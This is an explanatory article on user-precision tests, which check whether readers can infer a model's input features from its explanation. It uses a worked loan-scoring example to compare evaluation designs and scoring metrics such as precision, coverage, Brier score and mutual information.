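# User-precision tests: measuring whether people can infer input features from a model's explanation

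## What the test asks of people

A user-precision test measures whether people who read an explanation of a model's decision can work out the facts the model used to make it. Participants see the decision and the explanation but not the case. They answer questions about the case, and their score is the share of answers they get right. "User precision" is a working name, not an established standard. Similar tests appear in the literature as fill-in-the-blank tests, reconstruction tasks and comprehension questions.

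A model here is a program that takes in quantities about a case, called input features, and returns an output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set-up in which the features are properties of a person, such as age, income or blood pressure. The model turns them into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Developers usually fit such models to past data instead of writing the formula by hand, and the result can be far too complicated for a layperson to follow, so people want explanations. An explanation here is anything that someone shows a person to say why the model gave its output.

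### A loan model and five ways to explain it

Take a lender whose model scores applicants like this, with all amounts in thousands:

score = 2 × (income − 40)/10 − (debt − 10)/5

The model refuses the loan when the score is below zero. Every extra 10 of income adds two points, and every extra 5 of debt subtracts one. The average applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, scores zero and so just gets the loan. The model also receives the applicant's age but does not use it.

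One applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 15. The income lowers the score by two points and the debt lowers it by one, for a total of −3, so the model rejects the application. Income and debt are the relevant features here because their values affect the output. Age is also an input feature, but it is irrelevant.

The lender could explain the refusal in several ways, and other kinds of model allow still others:

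- A rule states conditions under which the model gives this output, for instance "income below 40 and debt above 10: refused". Anchor, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested on people, searches for rules that hold with high probability for cases like the one at hand.
- A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Measured against the average applicant, that is income −2, debt −1, age 0. LIME and SHAP are two widely known methods for producing such scores.
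- A counterfactual example shows a similar case that gets a different decision: with an income of 45 and the same debt, the score would be zero and the model would grant the loan.
- A highlighted image, or saliency map, marks the parts of a picture that counted most towards an image model's output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) is a user study of these.
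- Free text gives the reason in ordinary sentences, such as "the applicant earns too little to carry this much debt".

A well-known earlier version of the counterfactual example appears in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). An applicant was refused because their income was £30,000, and would have received an offer at £45,000. The paper stresses that this type of explanation describes how the decision depended on external facts about the person, not how the model works internally. In a user-precision test, people try to infer those facts from the explanation.

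### One trial

Suppose a study tests the feature attribution. The participant sees the decision, "refused", and the explanation, "income −2, debt −1, age 0", but not the application. The screen also shows the average applicant's income, 40, and debt, 10, with a note that a negative number means the feature lowered the score relative to the average applicant's. The participant then chooses the applicant's income band from "below 40", "40 to 60", "above 60" and "cannot tell".

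To reach the right answer, "below 40", the participant first has to see from the explanation that income lowered the score. They then have to assume that this lender, like most, prefers higher incomes, which the explanation doesn't state.

The next question is about debt, with the bands "below 10", "10 to 20" and "above 20". The applicant owes 15, which is more than average, and the explanation shows a negative number next to "debt" because the debt is high. A hurried reader can take the minus sign to mean that the debt is small. This reader could repeat every figure in the explanation and might well rate it as clear, but would still believe that the applicant owed little, which a user-precision test records as a wrong answer.

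A right answer should be interpreted more cautiously, because many people would pick "below 40" from the word "refused" alone. A proper study therefore also has a control group that answers without the explanation.

### The opposite direction from simulation

Researchers who want to know whether people understand a model have mostly asked them to predict what it will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard definitions of two such tasks. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give some other output. For the refused applicant, one good answer is an income of 45 and another is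 no debt, since either change brings the score up to zero.

Later studies kept the second name but changed the task. Hase and Bansal show people an edited version of the input and ask them to predict the model's output, which they argue scales better than collecting people's own edits. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used a similar task with invented aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read a set of rules, some observations about an alien and a recommended meal or medicine, then judged whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation. The task in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) was closer to the original. Participants tried to change the model's output by moving a slider to alter one attribute of a wine or a mushroom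 as little as possible. Below, "counterfactual simulation" means the prediction version, in which people say how the output changes when the input changes.

Unlike tests that show participants the input, a user-precision test requires them to infer the input's features from the model's explanation.

| Test | What the participant has | Question about the loan | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Explanation and application | Does the model grant the loan? | No (score −3) |
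| Counterfactual simulation | Explanation, application and decision | Would it grant the loan if the income were 50? | Yes (score 1) |
| User-precision test | Explanation and decision | Which income band was the applicant in? | Below 40 |

Let *x* be the list of the applicant's features, *f* the model and *e* the explanation. In forward simulation, people see *x* and *e* and predict the output *f*(*x*). In counterfactual simulation, they also see an edited input *x*′ and predict *f*(*x*′). In the user-precision test, they see *f*(*x*) and *e* and infer *x*ⱼ, the value of one relevant feature.

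A model gives one output for each input, so anyone who knows the loan formula by heart can answer every forward question without an explanation. The same person may be unable to work backward from a score to the applicant, because many different applicants can get the same score. An income of 25 with a debt of 10 also scores −3, and so does an income of 40 with a debt of 25. The explanation has to supply the missing information about the applicant, and the test measures how much of it people take in.

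Someone can also know every fact of a case and still misjudge the model. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in the bank and learns that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan. She plans to raise her income a little and save for two years. She will then be 34, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model treats a 34-year-old with a higher income the same way. She would get a perfect score on a user-precision test because she knows her own age, income and balance. Her mistake is about how the model behaves on a changed input, which a counterfactual simulation question could reveal.

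Tests in both directions can become trivial if the explanation reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal point out that this is often true of forward simulation in its original form, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME's explanations, for example, include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases other than those explained to them. In a user-precision test, the explanation can reveal the input, as the £30,000 sentence does.

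### Who reads the explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations of explanations into three kinds, by how closely the people and task match real use. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation has people do a simplified task, which is cheaper and lets lay people take part. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in a model. Both simulation tests are human-grounded.

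The loan trial above is also human-grounded if its participants are volunteers reading about a stranger's application. It would become application-grounded if refused applicants read their own notices and tried to find mistakes in the lender's records. Volunteers' scores are weaker evidence of how well refused applicants would do, because applicants have more at stake and know things about their cases that volunteers do not.

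A version of this test without people already exists for language models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied systems that describe in free text what a language model is representing internally at some point in a passage. A second language model, acting as the judge, had to infer features of the hidden passage from the description alone. It answered multiple-choice questions about the passage's topic, its tense, and whether a certain name occurred in it. To check that the judge was using more than the gist, they compared descriptions of near-identical sentences. A description of "Alice lent Bob a book" earns no credit on this measure if it conveys only that somebody lent a book.

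These results are a reason for caution about the human version of the test too. With four publicly released systems, the judge answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly, yet between 76% and 93% of the individual claims in the descriptions were false or unsupported by the passage. In one example, the passage gives a performer's real name, and the description replaces it with several invented names. A reader can evidently identify the kind of passage from a description whose details are mostly wrong, so a good score on coarse questions doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

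### Why anyone would want to know

Such a test is useful because many explanations are meant to tell people which facts drove a decision, and those explanations fail if people come away with the wrong facts. According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation can help the person concerned understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. The first two depend directly on getting the facts right.

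For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history from 1976, in which lawmakers expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". They had in mind reasons such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

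The current rules require less. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as the reason without saying that the residence was too short.

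In the loan example, an applicant who earns 50 and owes 15 has a score of 1 and should get the loan. But a clerk types 30 instead of 50, and the model rejects her application. The notice gives two reasons, "income" and "debt", and both are accurate, since the model scored both. The applicant knows what she earns but doesn't know what the lender's file contains, so she could easily conclude that 50 is too little for this lender and give up. If the notice had let her work out that the model had used an income below 40, she would have known at once that something was wrong.

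The lender could instead show the applicant her file. Colorado will soon require something close to this. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. People who have the data don't need to infer them, so a user-precision test would measure little more than their ability to read. The test matters when people get only the explanation, such as a notice that lists only "income" and "debt". Even with full disclosure, the applicant would see her age in the file but couldn't learn from a list of data that the model ignored it.

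## Defining and scoring user precision

To turn trials like the loan example into a score, researchers must decide which features to ask about, what answers people may give and when an answer counts as correct. Any of these choices can change which of two explanations scores higher.

### The formulas

For every case in the study, the researchers list the relevant features, such as income and debt for the refused applicant, and ask one question about each. The participant either gives a value or chooses "cannot tell". Then:

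user precision = correct answers ÷ answers given

coverage = answers given ÷ questions asked

"Cannot tell" doesn't count as an answer, so it lowers coverage and leaves precision alone.

Let *Q* be the set of questions and *S* the part of *Q* that participants answer. For a question *q*, let *v*(*q*) be the value the model received and *a*(*q*) the participant's answer. Coverage is the size of *S* divided by the size of *Q*. User precision is the share of questions in *S* for which *a*(*q*) matches *v*(*q*).

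*v*(*q*) is the value the model received, even if that value is wrong. Because the clerk typed 30 for the applicant who earns 50, the correct answer to the income question is "below 40".

What counts as a match depends on the feature. For a category, such as whether the applicant owns a home, the answer must be exactly right. Hardly anyone could infer an exact income, so numeric features need bands or a tolerance. Bands are easy for participants to use, but their edges are arbitrary. If the applicant's income is 39, a participant who thinks it is 41 picks "40 to 60" and gets no credit, while one who thinks it is 5 picks "below 40" and gets full credit. Under a tolerance rule, participants type a number and get credit if it is within a set distance of the true value, such as 5. But researchers choose that distance, and they could make almost any explanation look good by setting it to 30, so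 they should fix the scoring rule before they collect answers.

Letting participants choose their own range causes a similar problem, because they can always be right by giving a very wide one, such as "between 0 and 1,000." *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) addresses a version of this problem for language models that write open-ended text. A reader of the explanation expects a set of possible outputs, and precision is the share of cases in which the model's actual output falls in that set. A case counts only if the reader can rule out a large share of all possible outputs.

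Multiplying the two formulas gives a third quantity:

user precision × coverage = correct answers ÷ questions asked

Plain accuracy is the share of all the facts asked about that people inferred correctly. If "cannot tell" isn't an option, every question gets an answer, so coverage is 1 and user precision equals plain accuracy. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports this kind of accuracy. Participants read explanations of a trained agent's behaviour and chose its goal, a task on which random choice succeeds 25% of the time. They were right 213 times out of 400 (53%) with one explanation method and 115 times out of 400 (29%) with another. A "cannot tell" option might have shown whether readers of the weaker explanations knew they were close to guessing.

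Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use the same three quantities but call them guess rate, selective accuracy and overall accuracy. They asked whether a language model's explanation of one yes/no answer helps others predict the model's answer to a follow-up question. In one condition, GPT-3.5 made the predictions and GPT-4 supplied the explanations. With explanations, the guess rate rose from 0.566 to 0.914, but selective accuracy rose only from 0.843 to 0.882. Overall accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807, and nearly all of that gain came from GPT-3.5 answering more often. Someone who saw only overall accuracy would probably have concluded that the predictions had become much more reliable.

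The product also helps to check published figures. Another row of Hong and Roth's results has a guess rate of 0.332 and an overall accuracy of 0.358. At least one of these must be wrong, since nobody can get more questions right than they answer.

With several participants, the researchers must also decide how to combine scores. Suppose one person answers ten questions and gets five right, while another answers only one and gets it right. Pooling the answers gives 6 out of 11, or 0.55. Averaging the two people's scores gives 0.75, because the second person's one answer counts as much as the first person's ten. Either method can be defensible, but the product formula holds exactly only for pooled answers.

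### Two explanations compared

Suppose a study puts 100 questions to people who read explanation A and the same 100 to people who read explanation B.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 18 |
| User precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correct answers if everyone must guess | about 67 | about 75 |

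A has higher precision, but B conveys more facts, 72 against 54. B yields 18 more correct answers than A and 12 more wrong ones, so B is better as long as a wrong belief does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An applicant checking her file for typing errors loses little from a false alarm, so B would probably serve her better. If she were about to sue the lender over what it had recorded, she would want A.

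The last row of the table shows what happens if the researchers remove "cannot tell" and people pick at random among three bands whenever they don't know. A third of A's 40 unanswered questions are now answered correctly by chance, which brings A to about 67 correct answers. B gains only about 3, for a total of about 75. Precision is now the same as accuracy, and B scores higher than A, 0.75 to 0.67, although neither explanation has changed. A correction for guessing can remove the chance gains on average, but it can't identify which participants were aware that they didn't know the answer.

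Precision also depends on how cautious people are. With the same explanation, participants who answer only when they are certain will tend to have higher precision and lower coverage than those who answer on a hunch. The gap between 0.90 and 0.80 could therefore come from the instructions rather than the explanations. Comparing explanations at equal coverage is one way to address this. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used simulated users to compare an early version of the rule-based Anchor method with LIME in this way. It varied how readily the simulated user applied an explanation to new cases, and found that the rules gave higher precision than LIME at any level of coverage. In a study with people, researchers could collect confidence ratings and see how precision changes as they drop the least confident answers.

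### Other measures called precision

The closest established term to user precision is "human precision". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines it as the fraction of people's confident predictions about a model's behavior that are correct. The formula has the same form as the one above, but the test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's outputs.

Their study had 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students browsed ten of a model's predictions, then saw one or two explanations, and predicted its output on ten new cases before and after each round. They were to answer only if very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". One of the models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

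| After seeing | Precision | Coverage | Correct per 100 cases | Wrong per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 44 | 36 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61 | 28 |
| One anchor rule | 100% | 43.1% | 43 | 0 |

The last two columns are approximate because they are products of the published averages. They show the same trade-off as A and B in real data, with the anchor rule ahead on precision and LIME ahead on correct predictions. Students with an anchor made about as many correct predictions as students with no explanation, but far fewer wrong ones.

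Forced guessing would have had the opposite effect here to its effect in the A and B example. If students had tossed a coin whenever they didn't know, those with an anchor would have got about 72 cases per 100 right and those with LIME about 66. The students with LIME answered about 46 more cases per 100 than those with an anchor, but only about 18 of the extra answers were right, fewer than the 23 expected from coin tosses.

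High coverage can also mean that people are misusing an explanation. *ReX* (2022) extends methods such as Anchor to sequential inputs such as sentences, and scores 19 users in the same way. Some users of the original anchor rules applied them to sentences of the wrong length when they should have answered "I don't know", which raised their coverage but often led to wrong predictions.

Ribeiro and colleagues also refer to a rule's "precision", meaning how often the model gives the same output when the rule's conditions hold. The rule "income below 40 and debt above 10: refused" has a precision of 1 in this sense, since every such applicant scores below zero. A reader still can't tell from the rule whether the debt is "10 to 20" or "above 20". Readers who guess will sometimes be wrong, so their user precision will be below 1.

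*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures simulation precision. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write related questions, and annotators infer what answer the explanation implies for each. Simulation precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers. In the paper's example, GPT-4 says that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't. The measure therefore scores how well readers can predict the model's answers to related questions (counterfactual simulation), not what they can infer about the original input.

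The measure detects bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, simulation precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. With ordinary explanations, it averaged about 80% on a set of yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. However, annotators could infer an answer for only about 59% of the related questions, and the score excludes the rest. The 80% should therefore be reported with the 59%, just as A's precision should be reported with its coverage.

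The research group EleutherAI uses "precision" in yet another way. In its work on language models, a "feature" is a pattern of activity inside the model, and the explanation is a text description of what activates it. One such feature responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" has low precision, because it also fits many passages where the feature is inactive. High precision in this sense is not evidence of user precision, because nobody has to infer an input value.

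### Scores finer than right or wrong

Counting right answers gives the same credit to someone who is sure of a band and someone who is torn between two. Researchers can separate them by asking for probabilities. Suppose a participant thinks that the refused applicant's income is below 40 with probability 0.7, between 40 and 60 with probability 0.2, and above 60 with probability 0.1. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, adds up the squared gaps between these numbers and the truth. The truth counts as 1 for the right band and 0 for the others:

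(0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14

Lower is better, with 0 for a certain and correct answer and 2 for a certain and wrong one. The participant would have scored 0 by claiming to be certain, but couldn't have known that in advance. Given those beliefs, claiming certainty has an expected score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, while the honest report has an expected score of 0.46. In general, for someone who believes the probabilities *p* and reports *r*:

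expected score = Σ(*r* − *p*)² + 1 − Σ*p*²

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. A rule that scored participants by the probability they put on the right band would not be proper. The honest report would average 0.54 and a claim of certainty would average 0.70, so participants would learn to exaggerate.

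Many studies collect confidence on a rating scale instead. The Brier score can't be computed directly from these ratings, because "4 out of 5" isn't a probability, but they can still show whether explanations raise confidence more than accuracy. Hong and Roth also had 28 people guess yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Explanations raised mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the study had let people decline to answer, the explanations would probably have raised coverage much more than precision.

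For numeric features, researchers can record how far off each answer is. A participant who types 35 when the refused applicant's income is 30 is off by 5. Someone who saw no explanation and assumed an average applicant would type 40 and be off by 10, so the explanation may have halved the error. To compare errors in income with errors in debt, researchers can divide each by how much that feature usually varies. They should also report the median error, because one participant who types 30,000 where the form expects thousands can badly distort the mean. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the traditional ways of scoring people's predictions of what an AI system will do can also mislead, and in a study with 69 participants they used a measure called "Loss in Value" instead.

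Mutual information measures how much a person's answer reduces uncertainty about the true value. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. With *p*(*v*, *a*) as the share of questions where the true value is *v* and the answer is *a*, the formula is:

mutual information = Σ *p*(*v*, *a*) × log₂ [*p*(*v*, *a*) ÷ (*p*(*v*) × *p*(*a*))]

Imagine 100 questions about whether an applicant's debt is above or below average. Most participants make the mistake described earlier and take a minus sign next to "debt" to mean that the debt is small:

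| True debt | Answered "above average" | Answered "below average" |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | 10 | 40 |
| Below average | 40 | 10 |

User precision is 0.20. If answers were independent of the truth, each cell would hold 25. The two cells of 40 each contribute 0.40 × log₂(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.271 bits and the two cells of 10 each contribute 0.10 × log₂(0.10 ÷ 0.25) = −0.132 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Swapping the two answer columns would raise precision to 0.80 and leave mutual information unchanged. The explanation evidently carries information about debt, but people read it backwards, so the lender should probably fix the labels before trying a different explanation. Mutual information can't replace precision because applicants who misread the sign still end up with a false belief.

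It can take coverage into account, though, since "cannot tell" is one more possible answer. Suppose that in the A and B example the three bands are equally common, wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong bands, and people choose "cannot tell" equally often whatever the true band. A then conveys 0.61 bits per question and B 0.60. If everyone must guess, A drops to 0.35 bits and B to 0.53. A loses more because its readers have to guess more often, and nobody can distinguish those guesses from informed answers. Small samples inflate these estimates. With 100 questions, three bands and a "cannot tell" option, random answers would appear to convey about 0.04 bits on average, so a difference of 0.01 bits is too small to be meaningful.

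Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, divide mutual information by response time and call the result the information transfer rate:

information transfer rate = mutual information between people's labels and the model's labels ÷ average response time

In one of their experiments, people read a film review and labelled it positive or negative. Some saw the plain text, and others saw it with three highlighted words that an explanation method had picked as important to the model. Nobody saw the model's label. The rate was 0.020 bits per second without highlights, 0.045 with LIME's highlights and 0.072 with those from a simpler method based on how words vary with the model's predictions. In a separate experiment with book descriptions, randomly chosen highlights lowered the rate by 4.5%. Participants were assigning labels and could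 read the whole text, so these results don't show whether they could have inferred an input. For a user-precision test, researchers would replace the two sets of labels with the true feature values and people's answers.

The rate can grow much faster than accuracy. Without highlights, people labelled 78.0% of the reviews correctly and took 8.9 seconds per review. With the simpler method's highlights, they labelled 84.5% correctly and took 6.7 seconds. For two equally common labels, those accuracies correspond to roughly 0.24 and 0.38 bits per answer. The gain of 6.5 percentage points therefore provides over 50% more information per answer, and the faster answers raise the rate further.

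Dividing by time rests on the premise, stated by Schmidt and Biessmann, that quick answers are a sign of understanding. This seems reasonable for judging film reviews, but less so for working out someone's debt from a signed number, where hurried readers are more likely to make mistakes. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people who saw the weaker type of explanation took longer over their correct answers than their incorrect ones. Reporting time separately avoids penalising people for taking such care.

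Schmidt and Biessmann also measure trust by dividing people's rate of agreement with the model by their rate of agreement with the true labels. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects that this measures agreement, not reliance, because participants never choose between the model's judgment and their own. User precision doesn't measure trust either, since people can infer an applicant's income perfectly without trusting the lender's model.

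### Deciding which features are relevant

All of these scores depend on the list of relevant features. Researchers can read this list off the model's formula if they know the formula and it is simple, as with the loan model, but they must still specify whether "output" means the score or the decision. An applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 15 scores −4. With no debt, the score would be −1, and the model would still refuse the loan. Debt is therefore relevant to this applicant's score, but no change in debt alone could reverse the decision.

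For models that are too complicated to read, researchers can test explanations on artificial data from a process they designed, so they know which features matter. Schmidt and Biessmann call this the most straightforward approach and an important sanity check, but note that such a process is hard to design for realistic data.

Another option is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a feature and checking whether the output changes. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of ways to evaluate explained recommendations, describes two versions. A necessity test leaves out the features the explanation mentions and checks whether the item drops off the recommendation list. A sufficiency test keeps only those features and checks whether the item stays on the list.

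The two tests can give opposite results, as they do for the refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15. The necessity test changes one feature at a time to its average. Changing the income to 40 gives a score of −1, and changing the debt to 10 gives −2. The model refuses the loan both times, so neither feature matters by this test. The sufficiency test keeps one feature and sets the others to their averages. Keeping only the income gives −2, and keeping only the debt gives −1. Either is enough for a refusal, so both features matter by this test. The researchers can avoid the contradiction by checking whether the score changes rather than whether the decision changes, since replacing either feature changes the score.

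Ablation can also create cases that would never occur in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues kept some parts of a photograph and pasted other images over the rest to find which parts a model needed to recognise a beagle. They call the results "admittedly bizarre", and the model's behaviour on them may not show what mattered in the original photograph.

Researchers could instead take the features with the largest attribution scores, positive or negative. This takes little effort and works for many kinds of model, but it is circular if the same method also produced the explanation. Suppose a faulty attribution gives the refused applicant's income a score of 0 and debt a score of −3. Researchers who trust it will ask only about debt, and people can get every question right without learning that income was the main reason for the refusal.

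Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 people photographs of angry and happy faces. Only the pixels that one of three attribution methods ranked highest for an emotion-recognition model were visible. With 6% of the pixels visible, people named an emotion 663 times and chose "I don't know" 1,197 times, a coverage of 36%. When little of the image was visible, the best method's pixels led almost twice as many people to answer as the worst method's did. Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked photographs to the model, which is a natural way to check which method had picked the pixels the model relied on. No method was clearly best. A researcher who needed a list of relevant pixels for this model would therefore have no good way to choose among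 the three methods.

Some studies rely on human judgment about which features should matter. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025), which concerns network intrusion detection systems, compares an explanation's top features with a list based on domain knowledge. *Explaining Recommendation System Using Counterfactual Textual Explanations* (2023) measures "user-oriented" precision, the share of the explanation's features that the user's own review of the item mentions. Despite the similar name, this differs from user precision because nobody answers any questions. Both measures give higher scores to explanations that match people's expectations, but a model may well use unexpected features or ignore expected ones.

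A wrong list can distort the score in either direction. Suppose people read a faithful explanation and answer every question about income and debt, getting 90% right for income and 80% for debt. With equal numbers of each, user precision is 0.85. Now the researchers wrongly add age to the list because experts consider it important in lending. The explanation correctly gives age an attribution of 0, but this doesn't show how old the applicant is. If people choose "cannot tell", coverage falls from 1 to 0.67. If they guess among three age bands, precision falls to 0.68.

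Leaving debt off the list would raise precision to 0.90 and hide that some people misread the minus sign. The problem is worse when the explanation is false. Suppose the lender says it refused the loan because the applicant is 23. That is her real age, but the model did not use her age. If the researchers have listed age as the only relevant feature, everyone will answer correctly and the false explanation will get a perfect score.

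## What different explanations let a reader infer

Even with the right list of features, a low score has two possible causes. People may have misread the explanation, or the explanation may not have contained the answer. Researchers can separate the two by working out, before they test anyone, what a perfect reader could infer. The answer to each question can be:

- Stated: the explanation gives the value outright, as in "an income of 30 is too low".
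- Implied: the explanation doesn't give the value, but the value follows from the explanation, the decision and what the reader already knows.
- Unspecified: the value could be different without contradicting any of these.

An answer is unspecified if two applicants for whom the right answers differ would get the same decision and the same explanation. Let *C* be the set of all inputs that fit the decision, the explanation and the reader's knowledge of the model. An answer is implied if it is the same for every input in *C*.

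*C* shrinks as the reader learns more about the model, so a value that is unspecified for a layperson may be implied for the lender's own staff. Whether a value is implied also depends on how finely the question divides the possible values, since an explanation can settle the income band without settling the exact income. People may still guess an unspecified value correctly, and the explanation may make some guesses better than others.

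### Rules, counterfactual examples and free text

The rule "income below 40 and debt above 10: refused" gives an interval for each feature. A reader can identify the income band from it, but not the debt band, because two debt bands fit the rule.

A rule can also leave out a relevant feature. For example, an applicant with an income of 25 might be given the rule "Applicants with an income below 30 are refused." This rule has no exceptions, because the score is negative at any such income, even with no debt. The rule fits both an applicant who owes nothing and one who owes 50, although debt changes the score.

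The wording of a counterfactual example greatly affects what readers can infer from it. An extra thousand of income raises the loan score by as much as an extra thousand of debt lowers it, and the model refuses the loan whenever income minus debt is below 30 thousand. The table shows what readers can infer from three descriptions of the same change, assuming they know that a higher income helps and that the change is the smallest that would get the loan approved.

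| Wording | Reader who doesn't know the formula | Reader who knows the formula |
|---|---|---|
| "The model would grant the loan at an income of 45" | Income is below 45 | Income is below 45 and debt is 15 |
| "The model would grant the loan if the income were 15 higher" | Nothing about the level of income or debt | Income is 15 more than debt |
| "The income is 30. The model would grant the loan at 45" | Income is 30 | Income is 30 and debt is 15 |

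The first wording mentions only income, but an expert can use it to work out the applicant's debt and can only narrow her income to two bands. This happens because the income needed for approval depends on her debt, not on what she currently earns. To convey her current income, the lender has to state it or give both the target and the size of the change.

A free-text explanation can be accurate without narrowing down the input values. "The applicant earns too little to carry this much debt" fairly summarizes how the model works, but it is as true of someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 80 as of the applicant, who earns 30 and owes 15. Many readers would probably picture a low earner and pick "below 40" for income.

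When an explanation overlays highlights on a photograph, people can still see the photograph, so most questions about it are trivial. A map of the highlights alone shows where the important parts were but often not what was there.

### Working back from a feature attribution

A reader with the right background information can recover a linear model's inputs exactly from its feature attributions. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

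The attributions in the loan example are Shapley values, which SHAP is designed to estimate. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To compute them for an applicant, we start with the average applicant and switch the features one at a time to the real applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature *j* is the average change in the output when *j* switches, taken over all possible orders of switching.

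In a linear model the order makes no difference. If feature *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, average *m*ⱼ and actual value *x*ⱼ, switching it always changes the output by *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ*m*ⱼ, whatever the other features are. Therefore:

attributionⱼ = *w*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ)

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, gives this formula for linear models with independent features. In the loan model, the weight is 0.2 per thousand of income and −0.2 per thousand of debt:

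income: 0.2 × (30 − 40) = −2

debt: −0.2 × (15 − 10) = −1

Solving the formula for the feature's value gives *x*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ + attributionⱼ ÷ *w*ⱼ, so a reader who knows the weights and averages can reverse the calculation:

income = 40 + (−2) ÷ 0.2 = 30

debt = 10 + (−1) ÷ (−0.2) = 15

This doesn't work for age, because its weight is zero and the reader would have to divide by it. Rounding does little harm here. If the lender rounds attributions to whole numbers, −2 could be anything from −2.5 to −1.5, which puts the income between 27.5 and 32.5, still well inside the "below 40" band.

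Few applicants know the weights, so the next table shows what readers can conclude from "income −2, debt −1" with less information. It also shows what happens if they make the mistake described earlier.

| What the reader knows or assumes | Conclusion about income | Conclusion about debt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | None | None |
| The averages, and that the model favours high incomes and low debts | Below 40 | Above 10 |
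| The averages and the weights | 30 | 15 |
| The averages, and (wrongly) that a negative number means a low value | Below 40 | Below 10 |

The second row shows a flaw in the trial at the start. Without the weights, a careful reader could rule out a debt "below 10" but could not tell which of the other two bands was correct, so the study would have marked some good reasoning as wrong. The researchers should either show the weights or merge the two upper bands.

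The last row shows that the misreading gives the right answer for income. It gives a wrong answer only when a high value lowers the score, as with debt.

Readers also need to know which baseline the lender compares the applicant with. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that one common baseline sets every feature to zero. With that baseline, the same applicant's attributions are 0.2 × 30 = +6 for income and −0.2 × 15 = −3 for debt. Her income now has a positive attribution, although it is below average and counted against her relative to other applicants. A reader who knows the weights but assumes the baseline is the average applicant would calculate an income of 40 + 6 ÷ 0.2 = 70 instead of 30.

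The formula also depends on the features being independent, an assumption that *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) uses explicitly in its proof. Some versions of the Shapley value account for relationships between features by filling in the unknown ones with the values expected from the known ones. Suppose that age always rises with income in the lender's data, so that either can be worked out from the other. These versions then split the −2 equally, giving −1 each to income and age. The reader's calculation now yields an income of 35 instead of 30, and age appears to matter although the model ignores it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* has a similar example, in which a feature with zero weight gets as much credit as one that the model uses.

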